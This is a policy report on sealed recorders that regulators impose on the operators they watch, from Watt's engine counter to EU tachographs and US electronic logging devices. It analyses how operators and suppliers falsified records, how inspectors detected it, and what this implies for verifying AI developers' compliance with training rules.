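# Tamper-resistant recorders imposed on their own operators, and what they predict for enforcing AI training rules

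## How a recorder can be imposed on the operator it watches

Some laws require an organisation to keep a sealed device that measures and stores evidence of whether the organisation obeys them. Trucks in Europe and the United States carry devices that log their drivers' hours. Power plants in the United States, China and India run instruments that measure the pollution in their chimneys. Nuclear plants house seals and cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In this report, the recorder is the device, the operator is the organisation it monitors, and the verifier is the authority that relies on the record. The operator has physical control of the recorder and may gain from a false record.

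### Watt's counter

The arrangement is much older than electronics. From the 1770s James Watt, who had greatly improved the steam engine, and his business partner Matthew Boulton licensed their design to the copper mines of Cornwall, which needed engines to pump out water. According to Ross Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* (2020), a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Watt used a sealed counter to measure how much each engine had run, and his inspectors read it periodically to bill the customer for royalties. One counter from 1775–1785 survives. Its catalogue entry, the Science Museum Group's *Watt's engine counter and framed diagram*, describes a locked box fixed to the engine's beam. Inside, a pendulum swung as the beam rocked and drove a train of wheels with pointers that showed the number of strokes on a row of dials.

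The count mattered because the firm used it to calculate its fee. Boulton and Watt charged one third of the value of the coal that their engine saved compared with an older Newcomen engine doing the same work. "If we save nothing, we shall take nothing," Boulton wrote in a letter that Dionysius Lardner quotes in *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated* (1840). The firm couldn't measure the coal that a Newcomen engine would have burned, so it calculated the amount from the number of strokes. *Engine Dues*, a modern reconstruction of the sums for the Hallamanin mine, shows the method. A Newcomen engine of the right size would have burned about 2,500 bushels of coal in thirty days at a steady six strokes a minute, or 259,200 strokes. If the counter showed half that number, the firm assumed that the Newcomen engine would have burned half the coal. It then subtracted the coal that the mine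 had actually burned, priced the difference and claimed a third.

Every stroke on the dials therefore added to the mine's bill, which could be large. In *Power & Profit*, a study based on the firm's archive, O'Sullivan (2021) calculates that at the Poldice mine in 1785 and 1786, the royalty on the newest engine would have come to between 80 and 100 per cent of the actual cost of its coal, by the firm's own tables. The mine had the engine and the counter on its premises all year, while Boulton and Watt relied on a lock and occasional visits. With every later recorder too, the party with the motive to falsify the record has custody of the device.

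Mines accepted the counter because they needed the engine. Samuel Smiles, the partners' Victorian biographer, recounts in *Boulton and Watt (IV.)* that the firm put up its first Cornish engines without agreeing terms, and that the owners then saw no reason to pay, since they had bought the engines and nobody could take them away. After that, the firm would not begin an engine until the customer had signed an agreement. The firm had leverage before delivery, but a government's leverage lasts longer because it can forbid the activity itself to anyone who lacks a working recorder.

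Much of the dispute that followed was about what the count meant. According to the Science Museum Group, mine owners objected that the counter registered short and full strokes alike, although a short stroke lifts less water. William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)* reports a complaint that the firm's baseline was old engines without the engineer John Smeaton's improvements, which had raised the work done per bushel of coal by 40 or 50 per cent. Boulton heard that people at the mines felt tricked over the length of the stroke and over the tables as a whole. Both the operator and the verifier can thus distrust a recorder, and a calculation that only the verifier understands makes the distrust worse.

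Boulton considered a royalty based on the mines' profits instead, but O'Sullivan shows that he feared the owners would doctor their accounts to show losses. At Poldice the firm settled for a fixed payment of £1,500 a year, later £2,000, and fixed annual dues eventually replaced the calculation elsewhere too. A fixed fee removes the motive to tamper with the counter. It suited Boulton and Watt because they wanted money and had no interest in limiting how often an engine ran. An authority that limits driving hours or sulphur emissions can't substitute a fixed fee, because it has to know how many hours were driven or how much sulphur was emitted.

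### The chain from event to sanction

A recorder is one part of a chain with seven links. A physical event happens, such as a truck moving off. A sensor turns the event into a signal, and the recorder interprets the signal and writes an entry. A seal guards the equipment. Somebody stores the data and transfers them to the verifier, an inspector examines them, and a court or agency imposes a sanction if the data show a breach. An operator that wants to cheat needs to break only one link. *Monitoring and Metering*, which also covers prepaid electricity meters and offenders' electronic ankle tags, gives an example for each.

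The event may never reach the sensor. A household can wire a switch across its electricity meter so that current bypasses it. The meter still works correctly, but its reading is too low.

A sensor attack feeds a false physical signal to an intact recorder, which stores it unaltered. Some ankle tags, for example, work out their position from satellite signals. A wearer could use a radio decoy to retransmit the signals received at home, and the tag would report that the wearer was there when they were actually across town.

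The recorder itself may malfunction under conditions its designers did not test. In Soweto, South Africa, children noticed that one make of prepaid meter jumped to maximum credit when the mains voltage sagged from 220 to 180 volts. Soon they were throwing steel chains over the 11,000-volt lines to cause the sag on purpose and credit every meter in the neighbourhood. Recalling and reprogramming 100,000 meters almost bankrupted the manufacturer.

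Designers can make equipment tamper-resistant or tamper-evident. A tamper-resistant device, or the data in it, is difficult to alter. A tamper-evident device may be easy to alter, but the alteration leaves a trace that an inspector can find. The waxed paper charts in older truck recorders were tamper-evident, and forensic examiners studied them under microscopes (Anderson 2007, *Does Bob Go to Jail?*). A seal is a tamper-evident closure, which shows whether someone has opened it but does not keep anyone out.

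A seal can fail to break when someone tampers with it, or break when no one has. Some truck mechanics took bribes to wind the seal wire the wrong way, so that it loosened instead of breaking when a driver unscrewed the sensor. The strap of an ankle tag is supposed to break only when the wearer forces it, but some straps have broken in ordinary use. In a 2014 British case, the government accused a terrorism suspect of tampering with a tag, and the court had Anderson, a colleague and a student wear tags as a test. Anderson's broke when it caught on a radiator, and the colleague's came off after a game of football. The strap's fixing was found to be made of a plastic that cracks with fatigue, and the court eventually freed the suspect.

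Records are vulnerable when the operator stores them. Some truck companies ordered to produce their charts and pay records have lost them in suspiciously timed office fires. Inspections depend on honest inspectors, and some electricity company employees lied about when they had read the meters. To punish anyone, a verifier must be able to defend its recorder in court. In 2013 a British contractor prosecuted a woman for tampering with her electronic tag. The logs contained large numbers of false alarms, many without a good explanation. When the defence asked for the tag, its specifications and the false-alarm statistics, the contractor dropped the case.

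In procedural fraud, the operator cheats without physically tampering with the equipment, as when a truck driver logs some of the day's hours on a card borrowed from a friend. Stronger casings and better seals don't prevent this.

A cross-check, which compares the record with a measurement the operator does not control, can expose a bypass. South African electricity companies put a meter on the cable that feeds about thirty houses and compare its reading with the prepaid electricity sold to those houses. A gap suggests that somebody has bypassed a meter, by whatever method. But customers hoard credit and reading dates are misreported, which makes the comparison less precise, so *Monitoring and Metering* treats the result only as a source of leads for investigators and a check on the bookkeeping. A cross-check can be no more reliable than the second measurement, and it usually shows the verifier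 where to investigate before it proves anything.

### What a digital signature proves

Many modern recorders sign their data, and it is easy to expect too much of the signature. The recorder holds a secret number, its private key, inside a protected chip. It condenses each record M into a short fingerprint, h(M), and uses the private key to compute a signature S from the fingerprint. In the widely used RSA scheme, anyone who has the matching public key, a pair of numbers e and N, can then test whether

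S^e = h(M) (mod N),

that is, whether S raised to the power e leaves the remainder h(M) on division by N. If someone changes one digit of the record, the fingerprint changes and the test fails. Without the private key nobody can, in practice, compute a new S that fits. Anderson took the title of his talk from this test: for decades cryptographers had written papers in which a judge does the sum and sends Bob to jail.

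A successful test shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this record. It doesn't show whether the record matches what happened on the road or in the chimney, because the equation has no term for that. The recorder computes the signature S after the sensor has delivered its signal, so a false signal receives a valid signature. Truck drivers in Europe exploited this with a box that imitates a gearbox and whose false pulses reach the recorder properly encrypted. A key also doesn't identify the person using it, since a driver can sign with a friend's card. Signatures protect the data in storage and in transfer, which is valuable when the operator keeps the archive, but they don't protect the event or the sensor from tampering.

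### When cheating pays

Whether an operator attacks any of these links depends partly on money. Let G be the gain from cheating over some period, F the penalty, and q the chance that the verifier both catches the operator and makes the penalty stick. Cheating pays when

G > q × F.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gains €2,000 a month from false records and that the fine is €20,000. The probability q is the product of several chances, one for each of the later links in the chain. If an inspector visits in a given month with probability 0.5, recognises the fraud with probability 0.4, and obtains a penalty with probability 0.25, then q is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. The expected penalty is €1,000, so cheating pays. While courts let three quarters of the proven cases go, even paying for a guaranteed visit every month would raise the expected penalty only to €2,000, which equals the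 gain.

The condition is a simplification that assumes the operator is indifferent to risk and to its reputation, and knows q, which in reality it has to guess. Many operators would not cheat even at a profit. The condition also assumes that the penalty can reach the offender, which is doubtful when a company can close and reopen under another name.

### How many records to check

A verifier can rarely examine every record, so it checks a sample. Suppose that a share p of the records is false and that the verifier picks n of them at random from a large number. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of landing on an honest record, and all n picks do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

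1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 2 per cent of the records are false. A verifier who checks 50 at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, and checking 149 raises the chance to 95 per cent. If only one record in a thousand is false, the verifier needs almost 3,000 checks to have the same chance. Random checks therefore work well against habitual fraud but are poor at exposing a single falsification, which is a serious weakness where one breach is enough to do the harm.

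The formula also assumes that the operator cannot predict which records the verifier will pick, and that the verifier always recognises a false record when it checks one. The second assumption is more fragile. If a check detects a false record only with probability d, then d × p replaces p. With d at one half, the 50 checks in the example catch a false record about 39 per cent of the time. After a skilful sensor attack, a false record may look exactly like an honest one, including its signature. Without a cross-check, d is then close to zero, and so is the chance of discovery, however many records the verifier examines.

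Rules on AI training would raise the same custody problem. A developer that owns its data centres would house the device that checks its training runs, much as a Cornish mine housed the counter used to calculate its bill.

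## European truck tachographs

A tachograph is a recorder in the cab of a truck or coach that logs the vehicle's speed and distance and its driver's hours. EU law requires one in most goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and most vehicles that carry more than nine people. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) sets out the limits on drivers' hours, which inspectors check using the tachograph. A driver may drive for nine hours a day, or ten hours twice a week, and for no more than 56 hours in one week or 90 in two. After four and a half hours of driving, the driver must take a 45-minute break. The driver must also rest for at least eleven hours a day, though three times a week this may be cut to nine.

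Limits on driving hours exist because tired drivers cause fatal accidents. Anderson's *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998), a study for Britain's transport department, cites estimates that drivers falling asleep caused between 10 and 30 per cent of road accidents, while alcohol was a significant factor in about 3 per cent of British ones. About 50 people a year died in Britain in sleep-related accidents involving heavy vehicles. Anderson guessed that draconian enforcement might save half of them and that a breakdown in control might double the deaths. Haulage companies, the operators in this case, can gain from long hours. In one union poll, 40 per cent of employed drivers said they had been asked in the previous month to exceed their permitted hours. Some drivers cheat with their employer's help and some on their own.

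### From the gearbox to the inspector

A tachograph measures a truck's movement with a sensor that a fitter screws into the gearbox and secures with a wire and a lead seal. As the shaft that drives the wheels turns, the sensor sends electrical pulses along a cable to the vehicle unit, the part of the tachograph in the cab. A workshop calibrates the unit for the size of the truck's wheels, so that a certain number of pulses represents a kilometre and the pulse rate gives the speed. If no pulses arrive, the unit records that the truck is standing still.

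Older tachographs recorded speed on a waxed paper disc, which turned once every 24 hours under a stylus that scratched the trace. The driver wrote a name, date, starting place and odometer reading in the centre. Drivers carried the current week's charts to show inspectors, and companies kept older ones for a year. Under a microscope, a chart showed the speed second by second. Experienced inspectors could recognise charts that looked wrong, and they could often work out a truck's route from its pattern of speeds.

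Digital tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles in 2006. Each driver has a smartcard that holds 28 days of driving hours, and the vehicle unit holds a year's history. Workshops use their own cards to calibrate the unit, and police and inspectors use control cards to read it at the roadside. The new system kept less detail than the paper one. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, Germany had wanted a memory device with room for detailed records, but France insisted on a smartcard after lobbying by its smartcard industry. Inspectors had previously interpreted a trace, but the new system gave them a yes or no on whether the driver had broken a rule.

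The smart tachograph, compulsory in vehicles first registered from 15 June 2019, restored some of the lost detail. It uses satellite navigation to record the truck's position at the start and end of each trip, and every three hours on longer trips. A radio link lets roadside officers read data from a moving truck and decide whether to stop it. The second version, compulsory in new vehicles since 21 August 2023, also records border crossings and the places where a truck loads or unloads. Older trucks that work abroad had to switch to it too, by the end of 2024 if they had paper or ordinary digital tachographs and by 18 August 2025 if they had the first smart version, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026).

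### What 1,060 convictions showed

The best evidence on how people cheat comes from when tachographs used paper charts. Anderson drew on a British Vehicle Inspectorate survey of 1,060 convictions, 854 of drivers and 206 of operators.

| Offence | Drivers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural fraud | 68% | 71% |
| Interference with the signal, power supply, cables or seals | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the tachograph unit | 5% | 7% |
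| Radio-controlled devices and similar | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

About 69 per cent of the convictions were for procedural fraud, in which the offender did not tamper with the equipment, and about 24 per cent were for interference with the signal or supply. (*Monitoring and Metering* rounds these shares to 70 and 20 per cent.)

The most elaborate procedural fraud is "ghosting", in which a company's charts show more drivers than it has. Anderson gives the example of a company with depots in Dundee, Scotland, and Southampton, on the south coast of England. Every day it sends one truck from each depot to the other. The trip is about 800 km and takes about ten hours, which is too long for one driver to do daily, so the company should have four drivers, but it has only two. They set off from opposite ends, meet at Penrith in the north of England, swap trucks, insert new charts and drive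 home. Each driver therefore averages about ten hours of driving a day.

Each driver fills two charts a day and hides one. Suppose that an inspector stops the Southampton driver on the way home on a Wednesday:

| Day | Chart the driver shows | Chart the driver hides |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Penrith to Southampton | Southampton to Penrith |
| Tuesday | Southampton to Penrith | Penrith to Southampton |
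| Wednesday | Penrith to Southampton | Southampton to Penrith |

According to the charts on show, the driver stayed in Penrith on Tuesday night and drove legal hours throughout. Each chart is a true record of half a day's work, made by an untouched tachograph, so examining the charts or the seals will not expose the fraud. An inspector needs a hidden chart or outside evidence, such as pay records, weighbridge slips or ferry tickets. The job is even harder on the Continent, where a driver may work from a depot in France on Monday, Belgium on Tuesday and the Netherlands on Wednesday.

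Drivers also used cruder procedural tricks. They set the clock wrong to simulate a rest, passed off a hitch-hiker as a relief driver, or gave their starting point as a village with a common name, such as La Hoya (Spain has 17), so that nobody could check the distance.

Interference with the signal became common when the equipment changed. Early tachographs took their reading from a rotating wire cable, and a driver who tried to jam it was likely to break it. Manufacturers then switched to electrical pulses, which a driver could stop by short-circuiting the cable or fitting a blown fuse. Convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold. One manufacturer tried to discourage this by running the anti-lock brakes off the same fuse, but many drivers removed the fuse anyway.

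The most advanced device in the survey was an "interruptor", a small cylinder hidden in the truck's wiring and controlled by a key fob. It could cut the recorded speed by 10 or 20 per cent, or to zero, and then restore normal operation. Police who caught a speeding truck but couldn't find the interruptor had trouble getting a conviction, because a sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar.

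Only six convictions involved radio-controlled interruptors, although intelligence reports suggested that their use was becoming widespread. The survey counts only the frauds that inspectors recognised and proved, which may be a poor guide to the frauds that drivers committed. Procedural convictions outnumbered radio-controlled ones by about 120 to one, but if inspectors were fifty times as likely (an invented figure) to catch a procedural fraud as a hidden interruptor, the true ratio would have been only about 2.4 to one. The survey is therefore weak evidence that high-tech fraud was rare, though it is good evidence that procedural fraud was common.

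Anderson had no hard figures on how much cheating there was. Informed people in Britain generally agreed that 5 to 10 per cent of drivers were persistent offenders and that about half offended occasionally. The persistent offenders clustered at certain companies. When inspectors looked closely at those companies' vehicles, they found signs of past tampering in 20 to 40 per cent, such as damaged seals, calibration faults or suspiciously loose wiring. One operator with more than a dozen tachograph convictions had more than 500 trucks, so Anderson expected well-funded attacks on any future design.

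Many of the physical frauds needed a bribed fitter. Corrupt fitters wound seal wire so that it would loosen, and they also set the calibration so that the unit showed about 90 per cent of the true speed. The tachograph also drives the truck's speed limiter, which in Europe holds trucks to 100 km/h, so a truck with this setting could do about 111. *Monitoring and Metering* calls the link between the two devices a design error, because it gave drivers who only wanted to go faster a reason to falsify the tachograph. Prosecutors found it hard to link a bad seal to an individual, because seals were issued to the workshop and any fitter there might have used them.

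### Why encrypting the cable moved the cheating

An EU regulation of the late 1990s required digital tachographs to encrypt the pulses between the gearbox sensor and the vehicle unit, in order to defeat interruptors. The encryption was easy because both ends contain a small processor and have little data to send. It was harder to give both ends the same secret key, because the fitter who installed them might be working for the cheat. A telephone hotline for keys was unattractive because garage staff had already abused helplines to get unlocking data for stolen cars. One supplier proposed putting the same key in every sensor, but then extracting the key from one sensor would have compromised them all.

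One solution is called trust on first use. A new vehicle unit accepts a secret key from the first sensor that sends one, and from then on it accepts only that sensor. If the sensor fails, a mechanic with a workshop card erases the key, and the unit pairs with a replacement. The unit permanently logs each new pairing, so an inspector can ask why a truck has had four sensors in a year. However, one model used the same error code for a new pairing as for a power cut, so a dishonest workshop could pass off a new pairing as a power cut.

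Pairing and encryption protect the pulses only after they leave the sensor. The makers of interruptors therefore began selling the gearbox simulator, which feeds false movement to a paired and intact sensor. This was harder for inspectors to detect than the old fraud, because there was no spliced cable to find and the data passed every cryptographic test.

The EU responded in 2009 with a law against devices that "destroy, suppress, manipulate or alter any data", including before encryption, and required member states to check for them. It also required vehicles registered from 2012 to have a second on-board source of motion data, which inspectors can compare with the gearbox signal. If a driver stops that signal while the second source still detects movement, the record will show the mismatch.

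The value of the second source depends on its independence from the first. Both are on a truck that the operator controls, so someone who has falsified one signal can try to falsify the other. Satellite positions are more independent because the operator cannot reach the transmitters, although a decoy signal can still make the receiver record a false position, as with ankle tags. Satellite positions also expose large falsifications better than small ones, because they show only the minimum distance the truck can have travelled, which is the straight line between two positions. If two recorded positions are 240 km apart in a straight line and 300 km apart by road, a tachograph reading of 150 km between them must be wrong, but a reading of 270 km could be right. A driver who took the 300 km road could therefore hide a tenth of the distance without contradicting the satellite data.

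### What the cards can do

The cards created new opportunities for fraud. In 1998 Anderson expected criminals to forge them in bulk and sell them at ferry terminals and transport cafés, because the prototype cards all relied on shared secrets. *Monitoring and Metering*, published in 2020, instead describes the misuse of genuine cards. Some drivers borrow cards from friends or obtain two of their own, for example by applying once as Jean Moulin of Toulouse and again as Jean Moulin of Antwerp. European countries set up a shared database called Tachonet to catch duplicates, but it didn't work well, partly because applicants could leave out a middle name. Sharing data with it became mandatory in 2018.

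Ghosting survived the change to digital tachographs and for some years became easier. During the fourteen-year changeover, a company could run one old truck and one new one. Each driver then had a paper chart and a card, with five hours on each, and could no longer expose the fraud by handing over the wrong chart. By 2008 about 20 per cent of vehicles had digital tachographs, somewhat more than expected, and Anderson suspected that some operators had switched early because the new devices were easier to cheat. The small surplus is weak evidence for this. His 1998 study reports that operators would welcome digital tachographs because many already fed chart data into their fleet management systems, which could also explain early switching.

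A driver can also destroy a card by connecting it to the truck's 24-volt supply, and may then drive for 15 days while waiting for a new one. Static electricity ruins about 1 per cent of cards a year anyway, so prosecutors can seldom prove that an occasional failure was deliberate.

Workshop cards are more dangerous because they can erase evidence. If a mechanic uses one to set the unit's clock back from 10 July to 8 July, the entries for 9 and 10 July become unreadable. Somebody needs this power because clocks drift and sensors fail, so the system depends on cardholders' honesty. Britain requires truck mechanics to pass a criminal records check before they receive a card. But the convicted party is often a company, and no scheme licensed companies, so the owners of crooked workshops could start new firms under nominee directors.

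### Did enforcement matter more than technology?

Anderson concluded in 2020 that the switch to digital tachographs hadn't made things better and that more enforcement was needed. Experienced British enforcement officers had told him much the same in 1998. At that time, some countries hardly enforced the rules, and industry sources named two member states where almost nobody bought charts. In Britain the typical fine was £50 for driving too long or failing to produce a chart and £200 for falsifying one, so a driver with a false chart was better off not producing it.

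Uneven enforcement between countries made matters worse. German police enforced the rules much more vigorously than Italian police, so an Italian driver who normally left the tachograph empty would insert a chart to cross the Alps, while a German driver heading the other way would take the chart out. Stronger seals would not have prevented this. The eventual remedy was a legal change that lets Germany prosecute an Italian driver who lacks satisfactory records for the previous week's driving in Italy. According to the European Parliament's *Minimum requirements on minimum breaks and daily and weekly rest periods*, an EU regulation of 2024 also covers member states' power to penalise tachograph offences committed in other countries.

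Until March 2018, inspectors in Britain could issue an on-the-spot fine only for an offence in progress. For past offences found in the records, they had to summon the driver to a magistrates' court some months later, and foreign drivers often didn't turn up. The law then changed to allow roadside fines for past offences too, and the number of fines rose almost tenfold. The tachographs were the same as before, and inspectors had already been finding these breaches but often couldn't punish them.

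More fines don't prove that drivers cheated less or slept more, and *Monitoring and Metering* gives no figures for either. The tenfold rise also concerns offences visible in the record, and a roadside fine does nothing about a gearbox simulator that the inspector misses.

Digital signatures did little to make punishment easier. Judges struggled with printouts full of hexadecimal code and had no approved equipment for checking them. When police raided a suspect company, they fell back on their usual procedure of copying the hard disk, sealing the copies in evidence bags, and giving one to the defence.

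The case against technology is also incomplete, because nobody has compiled statistics comparing fraud on paper and digital tachographs. Officials thought they could spot an unrealistic journey about as well as before, but that the newer cheating devices were harder to find. In 1998, too, inspectors detected most tampering because the recorded distances made no sense, such as 600 km for a trip from Dundee to Southampton. Inspectors in several countries have since started checking journeys against records from outside the truck. The Dutch compare delivery documents, timesheets and fuel records at company offices. Italian police use the times at motorway toll booths, and the British check a sample of logged journeys against number-plate cameras. These checks combine technology with enforcement, so the two are only partly alternatives.

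### What the EU's figures can show

The EU requires member states to check at least 3 per cent of drivers' working days, through inspections at the roadside or at company premises. The results for 2021 and 2022 appear in the European Commission's *implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024).

| | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Working days checked | 108.9 million | 111.7 million |
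| Offences found | 2.25 million | 3.03 million |
| Share concerning recording equipment | 9% | 12% |
| Offences per 100 days checked at the roadside | 1.82 | 2.11 |
| Offences per 100 days checked at premises | 2.59 | 3.81 |
| Officers trained to analyse digital records | 20,058 | 17,081 |
| Units of analysis equipment | 13,031 | 8,336 |

The rising share of equipment offences does not necessarily mean more tampering, because the category also includes tachographs that have broken down. According to the European Commission's staff document, equipment offences found at company premises rose from 26,926 to 192,810, enough to account for the whole increase. Dutch inspectors checked more than eight times as many drivers at premises as before, and equipment offences made up 53 per cent of the offences they found there, so much of the European increase probably reflects a Dutch campaign. At the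 roadside, however, misuse and manipulation rose from 4 to 6 per cent of offences, while malfunctions fell from 9 to 6 per cent.

The Commission concludes from the higher detection rate at premises that checks there are more efficient than checks at the roadside. Part of the gap comes from missing driving-time records, which made up 35 per cent of offences at premises and 19 per cent at the roadside. Without them, the rate is still higher at premises, at about 2.5 offences per 100 working days compared with 1.7 at the roadside. Inspectors also choose many companies because they already suspect them, and a rate per working day does not measure how many hours officers spent finding each offence. Inspectors still have a good reason to look for ghosting at premises, because the pay and fuel records are there.

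Offence rates differ so much between countries that the differences must partly reflect how inspectors work, so nobody can judge the honesty of a country's drivers from them. Romania checked 21.3 per cent of working days, the highest share in the EU, and found 0.18 offences per 100, while Cyprus found 12.4. Slovenia's roadside rate rose from 2.69 to 44.67 in a single reporting period.

The capacity figures are more relevant to Anderson's argument. Member states were losing the ability to read the recorders while the recorders were becoming more elaborate. The number of officers who took part in checks rose from 54,679 to 60,040, but the number trained to analyse digital records fell by 15 per cent and the stock of equipment fell by 36 per cent.

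Only 2 per cent of the vehicles that inspectors stopped in 2021 and 2022 had a smart tachograph, so these figures are of little use for assessing it. Even the 2 per cent is doubtful, since Belgium reported 20 per cent while Spain and Greece reported none, more than two years after the device became compulsory in new vehicles. Member states had until 30 September 2025 to submit their data for 2023 and 2024, the first period to include the second version of the device. Remote reading might improve enforcement more than any earlier change because it lets officers choose which trucks to stop, but they need readers, which member states had to provide by August 2024.

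### Cases and rules in 2026

Drivers were still cheating in 2026. According to the trans.info trade press report *This lorry drove 634 km while tachograph showed only 301*, gendarmes in western France stopped a lorry and noticed that its recorded distance didn't match the distance it had covered. The driver handed over a remote control and admitted using it to hide driving time. The missing 333 km would take more than four hours at 80 km/h, about as long as a driver may drive before a compulsory break. The method resembles the interruptor of the 1990s, which was also discovered by comparing distances. The report doesn't identify the generation of tachograph, so we can't tell from this case whether anyone has beaten the smart version.

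The gendarmes demanded a deposit of €3,750. French law punishes such tampering with up to a year in prison and a fine of up to €30,000. Other countries have also moved towards criminal penalties. Since 1 August 2026, anyone in Sweden who falsifies, blocks or deletes tachograph data can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year, as can anyone who makes, owns or sells devices for the purpose. Swedish police may search drivers in some cases, such as when they suspect serious abuse of another person's card. In Spain, a 2020 Supreme Court ruling reinforced the treatment of tampering as document falsification, and offenders can face up to three years in prison.

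The Swedish rule on sellers may matter more than the prison term for drivers. *Monitoring and Metering* says most people won't commit ticket fraud unless someone industrialises it, making it easy and safe, and the interruptor and the gearbox simulator were both commercial products. Prison terms increase the penalty but don't make detection more likely. The Swedish search powers at least address detection too.

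The recorders also needed security fixes. Europe's type-approval authorities examine a model before its maker may sell it, whereas the American system began by letting makers certify their own. The European authorities must also tell the Commission when a security flaw calls for action. *Mandatory security software updates*, published by the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, lists two models for 2026. Updates became mandatory on 15 July for a Continental unit and on 1 September for a Stoneridge unit. The list doesn't describe the flaws. Owners may wait until the truck's next periodic inspection to install the update, so a vulnerable unit can stay on the road for some time after the authorities find the flaw.

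Since 1 July 2026, the tachograph requirement has also covered vans between 2.5 and 3.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders or do domestic work in another member state. These vans need the second version of the smart tachograph. Many borrowed driver cards had come from people who usually drove vehicles below 3.5 tonnes, and some of those people now need their cards themselves.

A new reporting form will make the effect of these measures easier to judge. Member states will use it to report how many remote readers their officers have, how many checks resulted from a company's risk rating, and how many checks found nothing wrong. The form applies from the 2027–2028 reporting period, for which national data are due in September 2029, ten years after the first smart tachographs came into use.

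## Electronic logging devices in American trucks

Most interstate truck drivers in the United States must use an electronic logging device (ELD), which records their working hours. An ELD does much the same job as a tachograph, but new models do not have to pass an official examination as new tachograph models do. Makers certify their own devices, and for years the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the agency that regulates trucking companies, added them to its public list without testing them. A trucking company, or carrier, could therefore buy its recorder from a supplier willing to falsify the record.

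### From the engine to the inspector

A federal rule published in the Federal Register, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), requires the devices. Most carriers had to comply from 18 December 2017. Until then, many drivers kept paper logbooks, which were so easy to falsify that people in the industry called them comic books.

A truck driver may drive for up to 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, and must finish driving within 14 hours of starting work. To check this, the electronic logging device (ELD) reads from the truck's engine computer whether the engine is running, whether the truck is moving, how far it has travelled and how many hours the engine has run. It also records the time and the truck's position. The device automatically logs the driver as driving once the truck exceeds a set speed of no more than 5 miles (8 km) an hour,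 and makes an entry at least once an hour while the truck is moving. Trucks with engines built before 2000 are exempt from the ELD requirement.

The engine data do not record what a driver does in a parked truck, so drivers enter by hand whether they are off duty, resting in the sleeper berth or doing other work, such as loading. They also certify each day's log. An inspector who doubts an entry for rest or loading needs other documents to check it.

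Drivers sometimes make honest mistakes in their logs, such as forgetting to sign off after a shift. The driver may edit an entry, and the carrier may propose an edit for the driver to confirm. Every edit needs a written explanation, and the device must keep the original entry alongside the new one, which makes the log of a compliant ELD tamper-evident. Nobody may change automatically recorded driving time into rest, but two drivers who share a truck may move driving time between them if the device credited it to the wrong person.

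At a roadside inspection, the driver sends the inspector a file that covers the current day and the previous seven. The driver can send it either over the internet, through an FMCSA web service or by email, or directly, by USB stick or Bluetooth. The inspector's software, eRODS, displays the log and helps identify violations. An inspector who relies on the file has to assume that it contains all the original entries. But the device's supplier can remove entries, because it writes the software that keeps them and often runs the servers that store them.

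### Makers that certified their own devices

Under the old system, a maker declared that its device met the technical specification, and FMCSA published the name. FMCSA did not test the device, validate its software, inspect its hardware or otherwise verify the maker's claims before listing it, according to the consultant Brandon Wiseman in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge 2025), from the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

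FMCSA issued a test procedure for makers to follow. The security company IOActive noticed that the procedure's quality assurance section contained the placeholder "Insert the Quality Assurance program here," according to a bulletin from a trade association, the National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA (2022)). The association found no guidance in the procedure on the devices' cyber security. The devices themselves had elementary weaknesses. Makers had shipped them with debugging functions switched on, and testers could easily extract the software. The devices lacked secure boot, which stops a machine from starting with unapproved software, and did not encrypt their communications.

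Before the 2017 deadline, an independent testing organisation, the PIT Group, offered to verify devices, and Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the supplier ERoad had signed up. Voluntary testing helps an honest supplier stand out to honest customers, but it does little about the rest of the market, because a carrier that wants false logs has no reason to pay extra for a device that will not produce them.

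### How carriers and suppliers falsified logs

Some carriers falsified logs by misusing the accounts on a device. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found an example after a truck and a bus collided in 2022. The truck's log showed two drivers sharing the work, but investigators found no evidence of the second one. The driver said that the carrier, Triton Logistics, had given instructions to stop when the legal hours ran out and call its hours-of-service department. Staff there would log the driver out and log in a new one, so that the driver could carry on. FMCSA later reviewed the company and found that this was not an isolated instance.

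This is procedural fraud, similar to the ghosting that British inspectors found with paper charts. The engine data were accurate, but the name attached to them was false. The NTSB recommended that suppliers keep an audit log of every driver login, licence number and change to the driver list, with the time and the name of the person who made the change.

In 2025 the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of enforcement officials and industry, found cases in which the supplier had altered the logs. According to Lockridge, staff with access to the supplier's servers could erase a driver's hours overnight without leaving a record of the edit, so that the driver began the next day with a full allowance. Jeremy Disbrow, the CVSA's roadside inspection specialist, said that tampered ELDs "usually look perfect" and that roadside inspectors often struggle to identify them.

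Disbrow also said that many of these suppliers alter the shipping papers and other supporting documents to match the false log. Inspectors check logs against these documents. When both have been falsified, an inspector needs evidence that neither the carrier nor the supplier can alter, such as the toll and number-plate records that European inspectors use, or the customer's own copy of a delivery note.

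FMCSA described the service in more detail in November 2026, when it removed 133 devices from its list. *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform* (Lockridge, 2026) reports the agency's allegations that some suppliers let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while their trucks were on the road, and that some uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections. Others allegedly produced logs showing trucks travelling at up to 130 miles (209 km) an hour, which made the driving time look shorter.

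The impossible speeds let a driver log fewer hours for the same distance. A truck that covers 600 miles at 60 miles an hour has been moving for ten hours, but at a logged speed of 130 miles an hour, the trip appears to take about 4.6. The log hides more than five hours of driving, while the distance still agrees with the odometer and the fuel receipts. Anyone who divides the distance by the time can expose such a log, which suggests that these suppliers expected little scrutiny.

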